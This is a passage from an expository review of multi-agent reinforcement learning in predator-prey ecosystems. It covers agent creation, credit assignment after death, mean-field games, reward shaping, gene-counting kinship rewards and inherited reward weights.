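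Deaths also cause a problem when newborns reuse the places of the dead. Suppose wolf 3 starves and, 20 steps later, an unrelated cub takes its place on the list. Formally they are one player, so the starving wolf's return includes the cub's payoffs. With a discount factor of 0.99, those payoffs still count for 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82 of their value, so death reduces the wolf's return much less than it should. Giving each newborn a fresh place avoids this, but the list runs out. At thirty births per step, the initial rate for the prey of Yang and colleagues, a million places last about 33,000 steps. A better solution is to end a player's return when its animal dies. This only replaces some future values in Fink's equation with zero, so the proof still works, and the animals that occupy one place in turn share a policy.

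Sharma and colleagues also prove a stronger result for games of fixed length in which players observe all past actions and forget nothing. Such a game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning its policies remain an equilibrium from every point the game could reach, so no player relies on a threat it would not carry out. The proof works backwards from the last step, so it does not apply to an ecosystem with an infinite horizon.

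### Predators that can create predators

Sharma and colleagues adapted a pursuit task to find out how learning agents use the ability to create other agents. Two predators hunt 42 prey on a 21-by-21 grid and can create more predators, up to a maximum of 10. Catching a prey takes two predators, each in a cell next to it. The prey do not learn. Each stays put with probability 0.3 and otherwise tries to step in a random direction, but it doesn't move if the step would bring it within a predator's reach. The episode ends when no prey are left or after 100 steps.

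A catch is worth a reward of 5, and each living predator loses 0.01 per step. Creating a predator carries a one-off penalty, which the living predators split equally. The study compared two rules for rewarding a catch. Under the size-inverse payoff, each of the n living predators gets 5/n, while under the size-constant payoff each gets the full 5 regardless of n.

The rules have very different consequences. Suppose a pair of predators would catch 10 prey in an episode. Ignoring discounting and the small penalty per step, the number of prey a trio must catch to justify adding the third predator depends on whether we consider each parent's return or the team's total.

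| | Size-inverse payoff | Size-constant payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of creating a predator | 10 | 50 |
| Each predator's return in the pair | 25 | 50 |
| Catches a trio needs for each parent to break even | 18 | 15 |
| Catches a trio needs for the team's total to break even | 12 | 10 |

Under the size-inverse payoff, a trio that catches 15 prey is better for the team but worse for both parents. Under the size-constant payoff, the team's total counts each prey once for every living predator. The newborn therefore adds 50 for the same 10 prey, which equals its cost, so the total breaks even when the trio catches nothing extra.

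The researchers trained several learning algorithms under each rule. In independent Q-learning (IQL), each predator learns from its own return. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) also uses each predator's own return but adjusts the policy directly. VDN (value decomposition networks) trains the predators' individual estimates so that their sum predicts the team's total return. MAPPO is a version of PPO whose critic, a network that estimates future reward and is used only during training, receives the whole team's observations.

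Under the size-inverse payoff, algorithms that maximise each predator's own return tended not to create more predators, even when this would have raised the total. VDN, which maximises the total, performed well and learned to create about six. Under the size-constant payoff, VDN and MAPPO easily reached the maximum of ten. IQL and PPO did not, although ten predators would also have been best for each individual. Creating a predator reduces each parent's reward at once, whereas the benefit comes later, from catches the newborn helps make, so a predator learning alone may struggle to connect the two.

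The ceiling therefore determined the number of predators under one rule, and the penalty for creating a predator strongly influenced it under the other. The number of prey also had an effect. In a second experiment, on a 25 by 25 grid, each episode had 20, 40, 60 or 80 prey. Sharma and colleagues compared VDN predators that could create others with fixed teams of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, which received the same penalty for each member beyond two. Small teams did nearly as well as possible when prey were scarce but missed many when prey were plentiful, and large teams showed the opposite pattern. The flexible group created more predators when there were more prey, and did about as well as the best fixed team at every prey level.

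Two smaller experiments tested whether agents can learn which agent should reproduce, and when. In a foraging game, agents of levels 1 and 2 had to gather food of levels 2 to 5. Agents next to an item could collect it if their levels added up to at least the item's level. A child inherited its parent's level, so the most efficient way to gather everything was for the level-2 agent to have one child, which raised the agents' combined level to 5. PPO, MAPPO and VDN all learned to do this, and IQL came close but varied more between runs. In the other game, a lone agent could reach a goal when a gate was open, but when the gate was closed it had to create a partner and use it as a bridge across a puddle. Parent and child had separate networks in this game. VDN agents learned to create a partner only when the gate was closed.

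These results show that agents can learn to control their numbers when the rules penalize reproduction. The games are still far from an ecosystem, because no predator dies, no prey is born, and a predator that catches nothing only gets a lower reward. Sharma and colleagues leave games with both creation and death to future work.

### A game without rewards

A game can model reproduction without rewarding agents for it. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, define an ecological game, which keeps the agents, states, actions and transition function of a stochastic game but replaces the reward function with a population function Γ. For each state s, Γ(s) gives the living agents and the parent of each one. Comparing Γ at successive steps reveals every birth and death, so a researcher can reconstruct the whole family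 tree.

The alive function does not record parents, because an equilibrium does not depend on who descends from whom. In a world without rewards, agents have no return to maximise, and there is no Nash equilibrium because its definition compares returns. Behaviour changes through inheritance instead. A child gets a slightly altered copy of its parent's neural network, and networks that help animals survive and reproduce become more common. Bejjani and colleagues simulated such worlds with more than 60,000 animals.

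Their rules also suggest a less arbitrary ceiling. Every animal must hold a fixed amount of a resource called biomass to exist, and it can reproduce only when it has collected enough extra to give to its child. When an animal dies, its biomass returns to the ground where it stood. The total biomass in the world never changes, so the population can never exceed that total divided by the amount each animal needs. Animals face a shortage well before the population reaches this limit. Under a list-based ceiling of ten, by contrast, predators can breed freely until there are ten, after which every further birth fails.

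### Learning from what happens after death

An agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions, but a dead agent receives no rewards or observations, so it can't learn whether the way it died helped anyone. Cohen, Teng and colleagues (2021) named this the posthumous credit assignment problem in *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*.

A clear example is the game Dungeon Escape, in which five agents share a reward of 1 if any of them leaves through a locked door. To get the key, one agent must run into the green dragon carrying it, which removes both of them from the game. A teammate must then pick up the key and reach the door while two other dragons hunt the survivors. If the escape comes ten steps after the sacrifice and the discount factor is 0.9, the sacrifice is worth 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 to the team. But if learning treats removal as the end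 of the agent's return, the learned value of running into the dragon tends towards 0.

The standard solution is to move a dead agent into an absorbing state, which it never leaves and where its actions have no effect. This is nearly the same as an idle place on the list, but the payoffs differ. The idle agents of Sharma and colleagues get a payoff of 0, whereas in the cooperative games of Cohen and colleagues the agents in the absorbing state keep receiving the team's reward. The dead agent now receives the reward of 1, so the estimate for the sacrifice can rise to 0.35. Whether an animal in an ecosystem should gain anything after its death is a separate question about payoffs.

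Cohen and colleagues argue that absorbing states work in theory but are wasteful in practice. A critic with a fixed number of inputs must be sized for the largest possible team, and researchers may have to guess that size when agents can create others. If more than half the team dies, the program uses more memory and communication for dead agents than for living ones. The same absorbing state also has to represent very different futures, since the team may win or lose after the same death, so its value is noisy and hard to learn.

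The placeholder value can make learning harder. The researchers trained networks to average up to ten numbers between 0.25 and 0.75, and filled the unused inputs with 0 to represent dead agents. A fully connected network needed more training when the count of actual numbers varied more. A network with an attention layer, which can process any number of inputs, received only the actual numbers and learned much faster. When the placeholder was 0.4, the fully connected network could not learn the task at all, because 0.4 could also be one of the numbers to average.

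MA-POCA (multi-agent posthumous credit assignment) uses attention in its critic, which estimates the team's future reward from only the agents alive at a given step. Training compares the estimate at step t with the rewards over the next few steps plus the estimate after them, even if the team has fewer members by then. An agent that died at step t therefore still gets credit for what its death made possible. To isolate each agent's contribution, the algorithm also estimates the team's future reward without knowing which action that agent chose.

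Cohen and colleagues compared MA-POCA in four games with PPO and COMA, an earlier algorithm that estimates each agent's contribution in a similar way. They ran COMA with absorbing states. MA-POCA learned slightly faster than COMA in the two games without births or deaths. It learned much faster in Dungeon Escape and in a relay game in which each agent creates the next, although COMA eventually found the best policy as well. PPO solved Dungeon Escape only about half the time, when an agent bumped into the green dragon by accident. PPO's reward fell during training, which suggests that the agents were learning to avoid the dragon.

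MA-POCA is designed for agents that all share one reward. Predators and prey do not, so it could apply directly only within a group whose members share one, such as a pack. Cohen and colleagues also leave open how to define the game when the maximum number of agents is unknown.

Later work has done more to identify further problems than to solve them. Saleh Abadi and Soh (2025), in *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems*, examined which assumptions of learning algorithms fail when agents come and go. Permanent arrivals and departures break three of them: that the set of agents is fixed, that rewards follow a stable rule, and that the same action leads to similar results. They trained three firefighting agents on a three-by-three grid for 160,000 episodes, using either a deep version of Q-learning or MAPPO. Average reward dropped when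 agents could become temporarily unavailable, training became less stable, and learning under changing conditions took about 1.2 times as long.

Saleh Abadi and Soh attribute these losses to misplaced credit, but their evidence does not establish this. An agent that is away recharging cannot fight a fire, so even a perfectly trained team would score lower, and they do not compare their agents with the best achievable score. The agents also always return, so the experiment tests absence rather than death. To fit a changing number of agents and fires into networks of fixed size, the researchers filled gaps with placeholder values and blocked unavailable actions. They call this "a workaround rather than a solution".

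### Infinitely many animals

Another approach, the mean-field game, drops the list of players. It assumes there are so many players that no single one affects the whole, and each responds only to how the others are distributed. A deer needs to know what fraction of the wolves is in each cell, but not which wolves they are.

*Learning in Mean Field Games* (Laurière, Perrin and colleagues, 2024) explains how this simplifies the search for an equilibrium. Researchers guess how the population will spread out over time and calculate the best policy for one typical player facing it. They then work out how the population would spread if everyone followed that policy, and use that to revise the guess. When the resulting spread matches the guess, no player can gain by deviating, so the policy and the spread form an equilibrium. Simply repeating these steps does not always converge. It failed in one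 of the survey's test games, where a method that averages the guesses from all earlier rounds converged.

The equilibrium is only approximate in a finite population. *Decentralised Learning in Systems with Many, Many Strategic Agents* (Mguni, Jennings and Munoz de Cote, 2018) shows that with N players, the most a player could gain by deviating shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so having a hundred times as many players cuts it to a tenth. But in that model a player's next state depends only on its own state, its own action and chance, so no animal could kill another. In the framework of Laurière and colleagues, a player's transitions may also depend on the distribution of the other players, so a deer's chance of dying could rise with the density of wolves in its cell.

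Their predator-prey example does not use that freedom. It has four populations on a grid of five by five cells, each starting in a different corner. Population 1 chases population 2, which chases 3, which chases 4, which chases 1. At each step a player in population p receives

r = −0.1 μᵖ + μᵖ⁺¹ − μᵖ⁻¹

where μᵖ, μᵖ⁺¹ and μᵖ⁻¹ are the fractions of its own population, its prey and its predators that are in its cell. Players gain by sharing a cell with their prey, lose by sharing one with their predators, and pay a small penalty for crowding. The game lasts 11 steps, during which the populations chase each other and spread across the grid. Each population is a probability distribution, whose fractions always add up to 1, so it can move but never grow or shrink. A player that meets its predator loses some reward and carries on.

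Mathematicians have built mean-field games in which the number of players changes. In *N-player games and mean field games with absorption* (2016), players leave the game when they cross the boundary of a region, and the survivors respond to the distribution of those who remain. In *N-player games and mean-field games with smooth dependence on past absorptions* (2019), the proportion of players already gone also influences how the survivors' states evolve. *Mean Field Games with Branching* (2019) models the players with a branching process, a standard tool in biology for populations whose members leave random numbers of descendants.

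These models still treat a population as a smooth quantity, as Volterra did, because they assume infinitely many animals, so chance events average out. The approximation is more accurate for a herd of thousands than for a few surviving deer.

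## What should a predator or a prey be rewarded for?

The rules of a predator-prey game limit what can happen to an animal, and the rewards determine what it learns to do. Natural selection spreads traits that raise fitness, meaning success in surviving and leaving descendants, but a learning agent improves only at earning its reward. Biology has no ready-made number to use as that reward, so most researchers write the rewards by hand.

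Most designs combine a few simple rewards and penalties. *Aquarium* (Kölle, Erpelding and colleagues, 2024) is a reusable environment of sharks and fish. A shark is rewarded only for a catch, while a fish is rewarded for every step it survives and penalized when a shark catches it. Yamada and colleagues gave predators 1 for a catch and the captured prey −1, and in a second environment added 4 for producing young. *PredPreyGrass* (2026), a simulation by the developer HBP1969, rewards only reproduction. Pursuit tasks often add a reward for getting closer to prey.

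| Event | Example of the reward | What the reward ignores |
|---|---|---|
| A predator catches prey | +1 or +10 | Whether the predator has young |
| A prey is caught | −1 | Whether the prey had young first |
| An animal produces young | +4 | Whether the young survive |
| An animal survives a step | +0.1 | Breeding, which usually costs energy |
| A predator gets one cell nearer to prey | +0.5 | Whether the chase ends in a catch |

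Two of these rewards are closer than they look. Suppose a deer lives for T more steps until a wolf kills it. If it loses 1 at death, its return is −γᵀ. If it instead earns 1 − γ for each step it survives, its return is

(1 − γ)(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹) = 1 − γᵀ.

The deer on the three-by-three grid earned 0.1 per step at a discount factor of 0.9. A penalty of 1 for dying would have given it the same best policies, because the two returns always differ by exactly 1 and so rank its policies identically. This holds only while wolves are the sole cause of death and the deer earns nothing else.

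Agents may fail to learn the behaviour their reward favours. Kölle and colleagues trained six fish to escape one shark, which followed a fixed chasing rule. When each fish learned separately, the shark caught a fish about five times per episode of 3,000 steps. When the fish were instead programmed to turn directly away from the shark, it caught a fish less than once per episode, and the fish earned more reward. So the reward favoured fleeing, but the separate learners didn't learn to do it. Fish that shared one network all learned to swim in the same direction. They did better than the separate learners but worse than the fish programmed to turn away.

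### Why the game is not zero-sum

If a catch gives the predator a reward of 1 and its prey −1, a game with one wolf, one deer and no births is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain always equals the other's loss. If the wolf catches the deer after T steps, the wolf's return is γᵀ and the deer's is −γᵀ.

Births change this. Suppose the deer, if left alone, has a fawn every five steps, and the wolf can eat each fawn at birth. Eating the deer now gives the wolf 1 and the deer −1. Sparing it gives the wolf 0.9⁵ + 0.9¹⁰ + 0.9¹⁵ + … ≈ 1.44 and the deer 0, so both do better. The rewards still add up to zero if we count the fawns, each of which loses 1. But the fawns don't exist yet and make no choices, so the only animals choosing are the wolf and the deer, which have a common interest in the deer's survival.

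Starvation strengthens that common interest, since wolves that eat the last deer will starve. Capture rewards barely reflect this, because a wolf that starves loses only the rewards for catches it would have made later. But both species lose fitness. Rewards for breeding or survival make the game general-sum even when unborn animals are counted, because wolves and deer can both earn them at the same step.

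Whether the game is zero-sum affects which policies count as good. In a two-player zero-sum game, a wolf maximises its own return by minimising the deer's. A wolf that minimised the deer's return in an ecosystem would kill the last deer even when sparing it would give the wolf a higher return.

Experiments show that predators rewarded only for catches can learn restraint. *Towards Ecosystem Management from Greedy Reinforcement Learning in a Predator-Prey Setting* (Ritz, Hohnstein et al., 2020) trained a single predator that learned to hunt only when enough prey remained to breed. *A Sustainable Ecosystem through Emergent Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ritz, Ratke et al., 2021) extended the work to as many as three predators. Each catch earned a reward of 10, which nearby predators split. A prey could breed only if no predator was in view and enough time had passed since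 it last bred.

In one demonstration, two predators hunted at most six prey. Early in training the predators hunted poorly, so the prey survived. Then they became good hunters and ate every prey before the episode ended. Finally they learned to keep about two prey alive. The researchers had not rewarded restraint, but leaving prey to breed let the predators catch more.

Restraint is harder to sustain with several predators, because another may eat the prey that one spares. Each predator is then tempted to hunt first, although all lose if the prey die out. The rewards therefore create conflict among the predators as well as between the species, and a group may fail to show restraint even if a single predator succeeds.

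### Rewarding the approach

Catches are rare while a predator is still moving at random, so a reward for catches alone gives it little to learn from. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used it in a pursuit task with 20 predators and 10 prey on a grid of eight by eight cells. With their settings, a predator's reward at each step is

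r = −1 + (1/n for each prey caught) + 0.5 (d_before − d_now).

Here n is the number of predators sharing the catch, and d is the predator's distance to the nearest prey. The −1 is a penalty for each time step. If a lone predator starts three cells from a motionless prey and walks straight to it, its rewards are −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. Without the last term they would be −1, −1 and 0, so the predator would get no sign of progress until the catch. Each step away from the prey gives a reward of −1.5, so the predator can't gain by stepping back and forth.

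Badly designed shaping can change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form that avoids this for a single agent. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole life the additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

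Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The additions can therefore speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

The same cancellation occurs for each player in a game when the other players' policies are fixed. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that this form of shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged, and that any other form changes them in at least some games. If animals can die, the potential must be zero after death. Otherwise a term remains whose size depends on when and where the animal died.

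The distance term of Dai and colleagues nearly has this form. With a potential of −0.5d, the correct addition would be 0.5(d_before − γd_now). Theirs omits γ, which adds a penalty of 0.5(1 − γ)d_now. At a discount factor of 0.9, a predator four cells from the nearest prey loses an extra 0.2 per step. *SAT-MARL* (2020) also omitted γ in another multi-agent task and found that it made little practical difference.

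Penalizing predators for their distance from prey matters more in an ecosystem. In the simulated world of Ritz and colleagues, prey don't breed while a predator is in view, so the penalty would discourage predators from staying far enough away for prey to breed.

The penalty for each time step would cause a larger problem. In a pursuit task, it encourages predators to finish quickly. But if predators can starve, and death ends the penalties, a predator that loses 1 per step and earns at most 1 per catch gets a positive return only by catching more than one prey per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, living on indefinitely without a catch gives a return of −10, while dying at once gives 0, so the best policy for most predators would be to starve.

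### Survival as the objective

Instead of choosing rewards for particular events, a designer can start from the goal of staying alive. Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, defined the goal as maximising the probability of surviving the next T steps. If the chance of surviving each step is p₁, p₂, …, p_T, then the chance of surviving them all is the product p₁p₂…p_T. Reinforcement learning adds rewards instead of multiplying them, but a logarithm turns the product into a sum:

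log(p₁p₂…p_T) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T.

So Yoshida made the reward at each step the logarithm of the chance of surviving it. A step with no risk of death earns 0, and any risk makes the reward negative. The deer on the grid had a 0.6 chance of surviving its most dangerous step, which would give it a reward of ln 0.6 ≈ −0.51.

The conversion is not exact when chance affects the route. Suppose a deer in thin cover has a 0.5 chance of surviving the day. If it runs for a thicket, half the time it reaches safety, and half the time a wolf cuts it off and its chance falls to 0.01. Running gives it a 0.505 chance, slightly better than staying. But the expected reward is ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69 for staying and ½ ln 1 + ½ ln 0.01 ≈ −2.30 for running, so the learner stays. Yoshida's proof accounts for this gap by showing that the expected sum of logarithms is a lower bound on the logarithm of the survival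 probability, so learning raises the bound instead of the probability itself.

Yoshida tested the reward on a battery-powered agent in a three-by-three grid. The battery lost 1 point per step and gained 5 when the agent ate food. The chance of surviving a step was highest at a battery level of 60, and eating poison halved that chance. Without poison, the reward at battery level E is −(E − 60)²/1000, which is 0 at 60, −0.1 at 50 or 70, and −0.9 at 30.

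The value of food therefore depends on the agent's battery level. Raising the level from 50 to 55 improves the reward, while going from 70 to 75 lowers it. A predator rewarded for each catch, by contrast, gains as much from its tenth meal of the day as from its first. Yoshida's agent learned to keep its battery near 60 and to avoid the poison. Agents acting at random typically died within 25 steps.

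The agent lived alone, so the experiment doesn't show how the reward works among competitors. The agent or its body must also know the chance of surviving each step. Yoshida suggests that evolution could supply this knowledge, and notes that other rewards might teach survival faster.

Survival is also only part of fitness. Breeding usually uses energy and can expose an animal to danger, so an agent rewarded only for its own survival has a reason to avoid it. If every deer learned not to breed, the species would die out.

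### Counting copies of genes

Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a reward that covers both survival and reproduction. Each agent carries a list of N genes, written as whole numbers. The kinship of agents i and j is the share of positions at which their genes match:

k(i, j) = (number of matching genes) / N.

Two clones have a kinship of 1, and two agents with 24 of 32 genes in common have a kinship of 0.75. While agent i is alive, its reward at each step is its total kinship with every living agent, including itself:

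rᵢ = Σⱼ k(i, j).

When it dies, it receives one final reward for all the copies of its genes that will exist afterwards. If it is dead from step T onwards, the final reward is

Σ γᵗ⁻ᵀ Σⱼ k(i, j), with t running from T to infinity and j over the agents alive at step t.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and an agent belongs to a family of three clones, counting itself. If all three live on, it earns 3 per step, for a discounted total of 3 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 30. If its death would let four other clones live on, its final reward is 4 × 10 = 40, so it does better by dying. If only three others would survive, both choices would be worth 30.

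The same arithmetic applies to more distant relatives. Two siblings that each share half of an agent's genes are together worth as much as the agent itself. Abrantes and colleagues quote the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who joked that he would die for two brothers or eight first cousins.

The final reward is hard to compute because it depends on everything that happens after the agent's death. With up to 100 agents and a discount factor of 0.9, a simulation would have to run for 88 more steps to get within 0.1 of the true value. The algorithm instead averages the surviving clones' estimates of future reward, each of which already counts the whole family. In the example, each of the four survivors has a true value of 40, so the average is 40, exactly the dead agent's final reward. For partial relatives, the algorithm weights each survivor's estimate by kinship, and the result is approximate.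 This extends VDN, which adds up a team's estimates, to families whose membership changes.

### What the gene-counting agents learned

Abrantes and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 50 by 50 cells with a single species whose members could kill and eat each other. An agent used one unit of food per step, was fertile between ages 5 and 40, and died by age 50. A fertile agent bred automatically when it had more than 20 units of food and an empty cell beside it, and it gave its child 10 units. Two attacks killed an agent, and the killer received half of the victim's food.

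The first experiment started with five families. Each agent had a single gene, which it passed on unchanged, so agents were either clones or entirely unrelated. The researchers trained five networks and described four periods in the results:

- At first the agents learned to find food and to attack every stranger they met.
- As they gathered food more efficiently they began to breed, but relatives now met more often, and violence within families reached its peak.
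- The agents then stopped attacking relatives while still fighting strangers, and the average life span reached its highest level.
- Finally, old agents that could no longer breed let younger relatives eat them. Life spans fell and the population grew.

The last behaviour follows from the reward. Suppose a 45-year-old agent has 24 units of food and at most five more steps to live. At a discount factor of 0.9, those steps add about 4.1 to its return. If a relative eats it, the relative gains 12 units. If those units allow one extra birth straight away, and the child lives 30 steps, the child adds about 9.6, so the old agent gets a higher return from being eaten than from living on.

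To check whether cannibalism helped, the researchers blocked all attacks within one family and compared its size over 90 test runs. The family did worse without cannibalism. In the same test before the fourth period, it did better without cannibalism, so the agents first had to learn when eating relatives was useful.

Other details limit how well these results apply to animals. Each agent saw its kinship with every agent in view as a number. The agents had to learn to use this number, but they didn't have to work out who their relatives were from smell, appearance or past contact. The researchers also used a denser reward, based on the food relatives collected, to produce the clearest version of the four periods. The original reward produced the same periods, but less smoothly, as families fell behind and caught up.

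The team also compared its method with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy. CMA-ES draws many random sets of network weights, scores how each behaves, and shifts later draws towards the weights that scored well. It learns only from final scores, whereas reinforcement learning also uses what happened at each step. Both methods used the same small network and 20 processors. The gene-counting agents reached larger populations, lived longer and had more young than the CMA-ES agents. When the best two families from each method shared a world, the CMA-ES families quickly died out.

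This supports the method in one small world, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning is better than evolution in general. CMA-ES was designed for problems with a fixed target, and here the other families kept changing. The families it trained had learned to sweep the map together in a diagonal line, which worked only when no rival interfered.

In a second experiment, each agent had 32 genes and two parents, so it could have any of 33 levels of kinship with another agent. Agents had to approach others to breed, which put them at risk of attack. They became steadily better at preserving the founders' genes and appeared to gather in one region to find mates.

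### What has followed

Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) argued in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* that the second experiment had not clearly shown social behaviour beyond that of ordinary teams. They tested a similar reward in a simpler game. Each agent's reward is its own payoff plus the other agent's payoff multiplied by h, the share of their genes that match. An agent can give up c of its own payoff to give its partner a benefit b. Helping increases the agent's reward if hb > c, which is Hamilton's rule, a standard result in biology about when animals should help relatives.

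In a network of 64 Q-learning agents, cooperation followed this rule, and without the kinship term no agent helped. The match with biology is not very surprising, because helping raises an agent's reward exactly when the rule's condition holds. The experiment mainly confirms that the agents could learn when to help.

The choice of genes also affects whether agents gain by helping strangers. Each agent had six genes with two possible values, so two random agents matched at three of them on average. If helping gives the recipient three times what the helper loses, an agent gains by helping the average stranger. A designer who wants strangers to compete has to use more gene values or subtract the average similarity.

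Rosseau and colleagues proposed three rewards for ecosystems in which agents breed and die, but had not yet tested them. The first gives a reward for each distinct set of genes still alive, so one surviving copy counts as much as a hundred. The second rewards births and penalizes deaths, weighted by kinship. The third counts all living copies at each step, like the reward of Abrantes and colleagues.

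The last two rewards are nearly the same objective. Let C_t be the weighted number of copies at step t. Rewarding the change C_t − C_(t−1) gives a discounted total equal to (1 − γ) times the total from rewarding C_t, minus a constant. The deer's penalty for dying and its reward for surviving are related in the same way. If an agent's return continues to count copies after its death, the two copy-based rewards therefore rank its policies identically, although one may be easier to learn from.

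### The gap between reward and fitness

Abrantes and colleagues call a reward aligned with evolution when maximising it also maximises fitness. In nature, evolution gradually adjusts what animals find pleasant or painful, but the rewards that maximise fitness keep changing because other animals are changing too. A reward that counts surviving copies of an animal's genes avoids this problem, since more copies are better whatever its rivals do, but maximising it can still fail to maximise fitness.

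A reward based on the expected number of copies can hide the risk of extinction. Suppose that in every generation a family either triples in size or dies out, with equal probability. After ten generations its expected size is about 58 times what it was, but the chance that it still exists is 1 in 1,024. The reward would still favour this gamble over a stable family. Abrantes and colleagues proposed a different reward for future work, the logarithm of the growth in copies from one step to the next, which would make extinction an infinite loss.

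Discounting can also make the reward favour a policy that ends in extinction. Suppose each of ten cloned wolves is rewarded at every step with the number of clones alive, and the discount factor is 0.9. Living with their prey indefinitely is worth 100 to each wolf. If they overhunt, there will be 11 wolves for 100 steps and then none, which is worth about 110.

The genes may also have little to do with behaviour. In the experiments of Abrantes and colleagues, a gene was a family label and did not encode the agent's policy. An agent could therefore become better at spreading the label without passing on anything it had learned.

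The more basic objection is that no real animal could receive such a reward. Computing it requires knowing the genes of every living agent, and the final reward depends on what happens after the recipient dies. Abrantes and colleagues acknowledge that the reward is "given by God, and therefore, only possible within a simulation".

This objection matters less for finding policies that help a family survive, because the reward is needed only during training, when a simulator can compute it. It is serious for explaining how animals learn, because a deer learns from hunger, pain and fear, not from a count of its relatives. Simulations can come closer to animal learning by evolving the rewards, as in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), where agents inherit the weights that determine what they find rewarding. Other simulations use no reward at all. In *Emergent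 kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues, 2024), parents evolved to feed their own young although nothing in the program counted genes.

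## What happens when rewards are inherited or left out?

Real animals inherit their rewards. Deer that were afraid of wolves left more fawns than deer that were not, so fear spread. Some simulations copy this process, and others drop rewards and let parents pass on behaviour directly. Either way, the researcher gives up some control over what the animals do, and many of these simulations have ended in extinction.

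### Rewards that pass from parent to child

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, tried inherited rewards in a world without predators. Earlier researchers had mostly evolved rewards for one agent at a time, or had used a program that picked the best performers to breed. Here, round animals move around a walled, two-dimensional space looking for food, and each has a store of energy E. A food item adds 1 unit. Every step costs a basic amount of energy, plus more if the animal pushes itself harder. The animal's reward at each step is

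r = w_food × (items eaten) + 0.01 × w_act × (effort)

The two weights, w_food and w_act, are fixed at birth. A positive w_food makes eating rewarding, and a negative w_act makes movement unpleasant, like fatigue. The animal learns throughout its life to increase the reward these weights define.

Nothing in the program ranks the animals. Each one faces its own chance of dying at every step, which depends on its energy and its age t:

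h(E, t) = 0.01 / (1 + 0.02 exp(0.2E)) + 0.0000002 exp(0.000004t)

The first term is the risk of death from hunger, which is about 1 in 100 per step for an animal with no energy, 1 in 900 at 30 units and 1 in 44,000 at 50 units. The second term is the risk of death from old age, which grows about 55-fold over a million steps, roughly the longest an animal can expect to live.

The chance of producing a child at each step rises with energy:

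b(E) = 0.0004 / (1 + exp(−0.1E))

In Kanagawa and Doya's description and graph, births increase with energy, although the published formula lacks the minus sign this would require. A parent gives its child 40% of its energy, so a parent with 50 units drops to 30, and its risk of dying at the next step rises about fiftyfold. The child starts near its parent with 20 units.

The child inherits its parent's two weights, each changed by a random number from a Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but produces extreme values far more often. At the chosen scale, half of all mutations change a weight by less than 0.02, while about 1 in 16 change it by more than 0.2. These occasional large changes can give a child a very different reward from its parent's.

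Positive rewards for food evolved from random starting values. Rewards for movement split into two groups, one slightly negative and the other strongly positive. The positive group surprised the researchers, because an animal that enjoys moving wastes energy. When food was too plentiful, the rewards stopped evolving, presumably because animals survived regardless of what they found rewarding.

### Adding predators

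In 2025 the two researchers added predators to this kind of world, and they revised the work in 2026. Both species now learn, and both inherit their rewards. At each step the energy of a prey and of a predator changes as follows:

prey: E ← E + (energy from food) − c_b − c_a × effort

predator: E ← E + 0.6 × (energy of the prey it eats) − c_b − c_a × effort

Each species has its own constants for basic energy use, c_b, and for effort, c_a. An animal moving at full effort burns three times as much energy as one at rest. Predators burn about ten times as much energy as prey.

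Births and deaths follow curves of the same general shape as before, with different constants for each species. The prey's risk of dying climbs steeply when its energy falls below about 15 units. A prey needs about 30 units before its chance of breeding rises much, and a predator needs 260 or more.

With these numbers, a predator that catches a prey with 30 units of energy gains 60% of that, or 18 units. Starting from nothing, it would need 15 such meals to reach 260 units, even if it burned no energy while hunting. By contrast, the predators of Yang and colleagues bred at a fixed rate regardless of how much they had eaten. The 2025 version of the new world averaged about 276 prey and 26 predators in its default setting, whereas the equations fitted to the world of Yang and colleagues implied more predators than prey.

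Each animal has four inherited reward weights:

r = w_eat × (food or prey eaten) + w_act × (effort) + w_prey × (prey in view) + w_pred × (predators in view)

This leaves out fixed scaling factors. The founders' weights came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, so about half of the founders found eating unpleasant. In prey, a negative w_pred works like fear, and a positive w_prey works like a social reward for seeing other prey.

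A newborn inherits these reward weights, including any fear of predators, but nothing that its parent learned. It starts with an untrained neural network and learns by PPO, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. The discount factor is 0.999, which gives an effective horizon of 1,000 steps. PPO gathers 1,024 steps of experience for each round of learning, so a young prey at first moves more or less at random, even if its parent was an expert at avoiding predators.

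Many real animals also acquire fear partly by inheritance and partly by learning, according to *The evolution of fear-acquisition strategies under predation* (2024), though little is known about why such mixtures are common. In the simulation, the researchers fixed the mixture, so an animal always inherits how it feels about seeing a predator and has to learn how to respond.

### Fear and its alternatives

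Each run lasted 10.24 million steps, and the researchers analysed five runs per setting, each with a different random seed. Prey often evolved a fear of predators, but not always. In every run of the default setting, prey with negative weights for predators lived alongside prey with positive ones. Negative weights were dominant in two runs, and positive weights were more common in two others.

The family trees show that these were separate lineages with different defences. Prey in one lineage found predators unpleasant and learned to avoid them. In another, the weights for seeing predators and for seeing other prey were both positive, and the prey gathered in groups.

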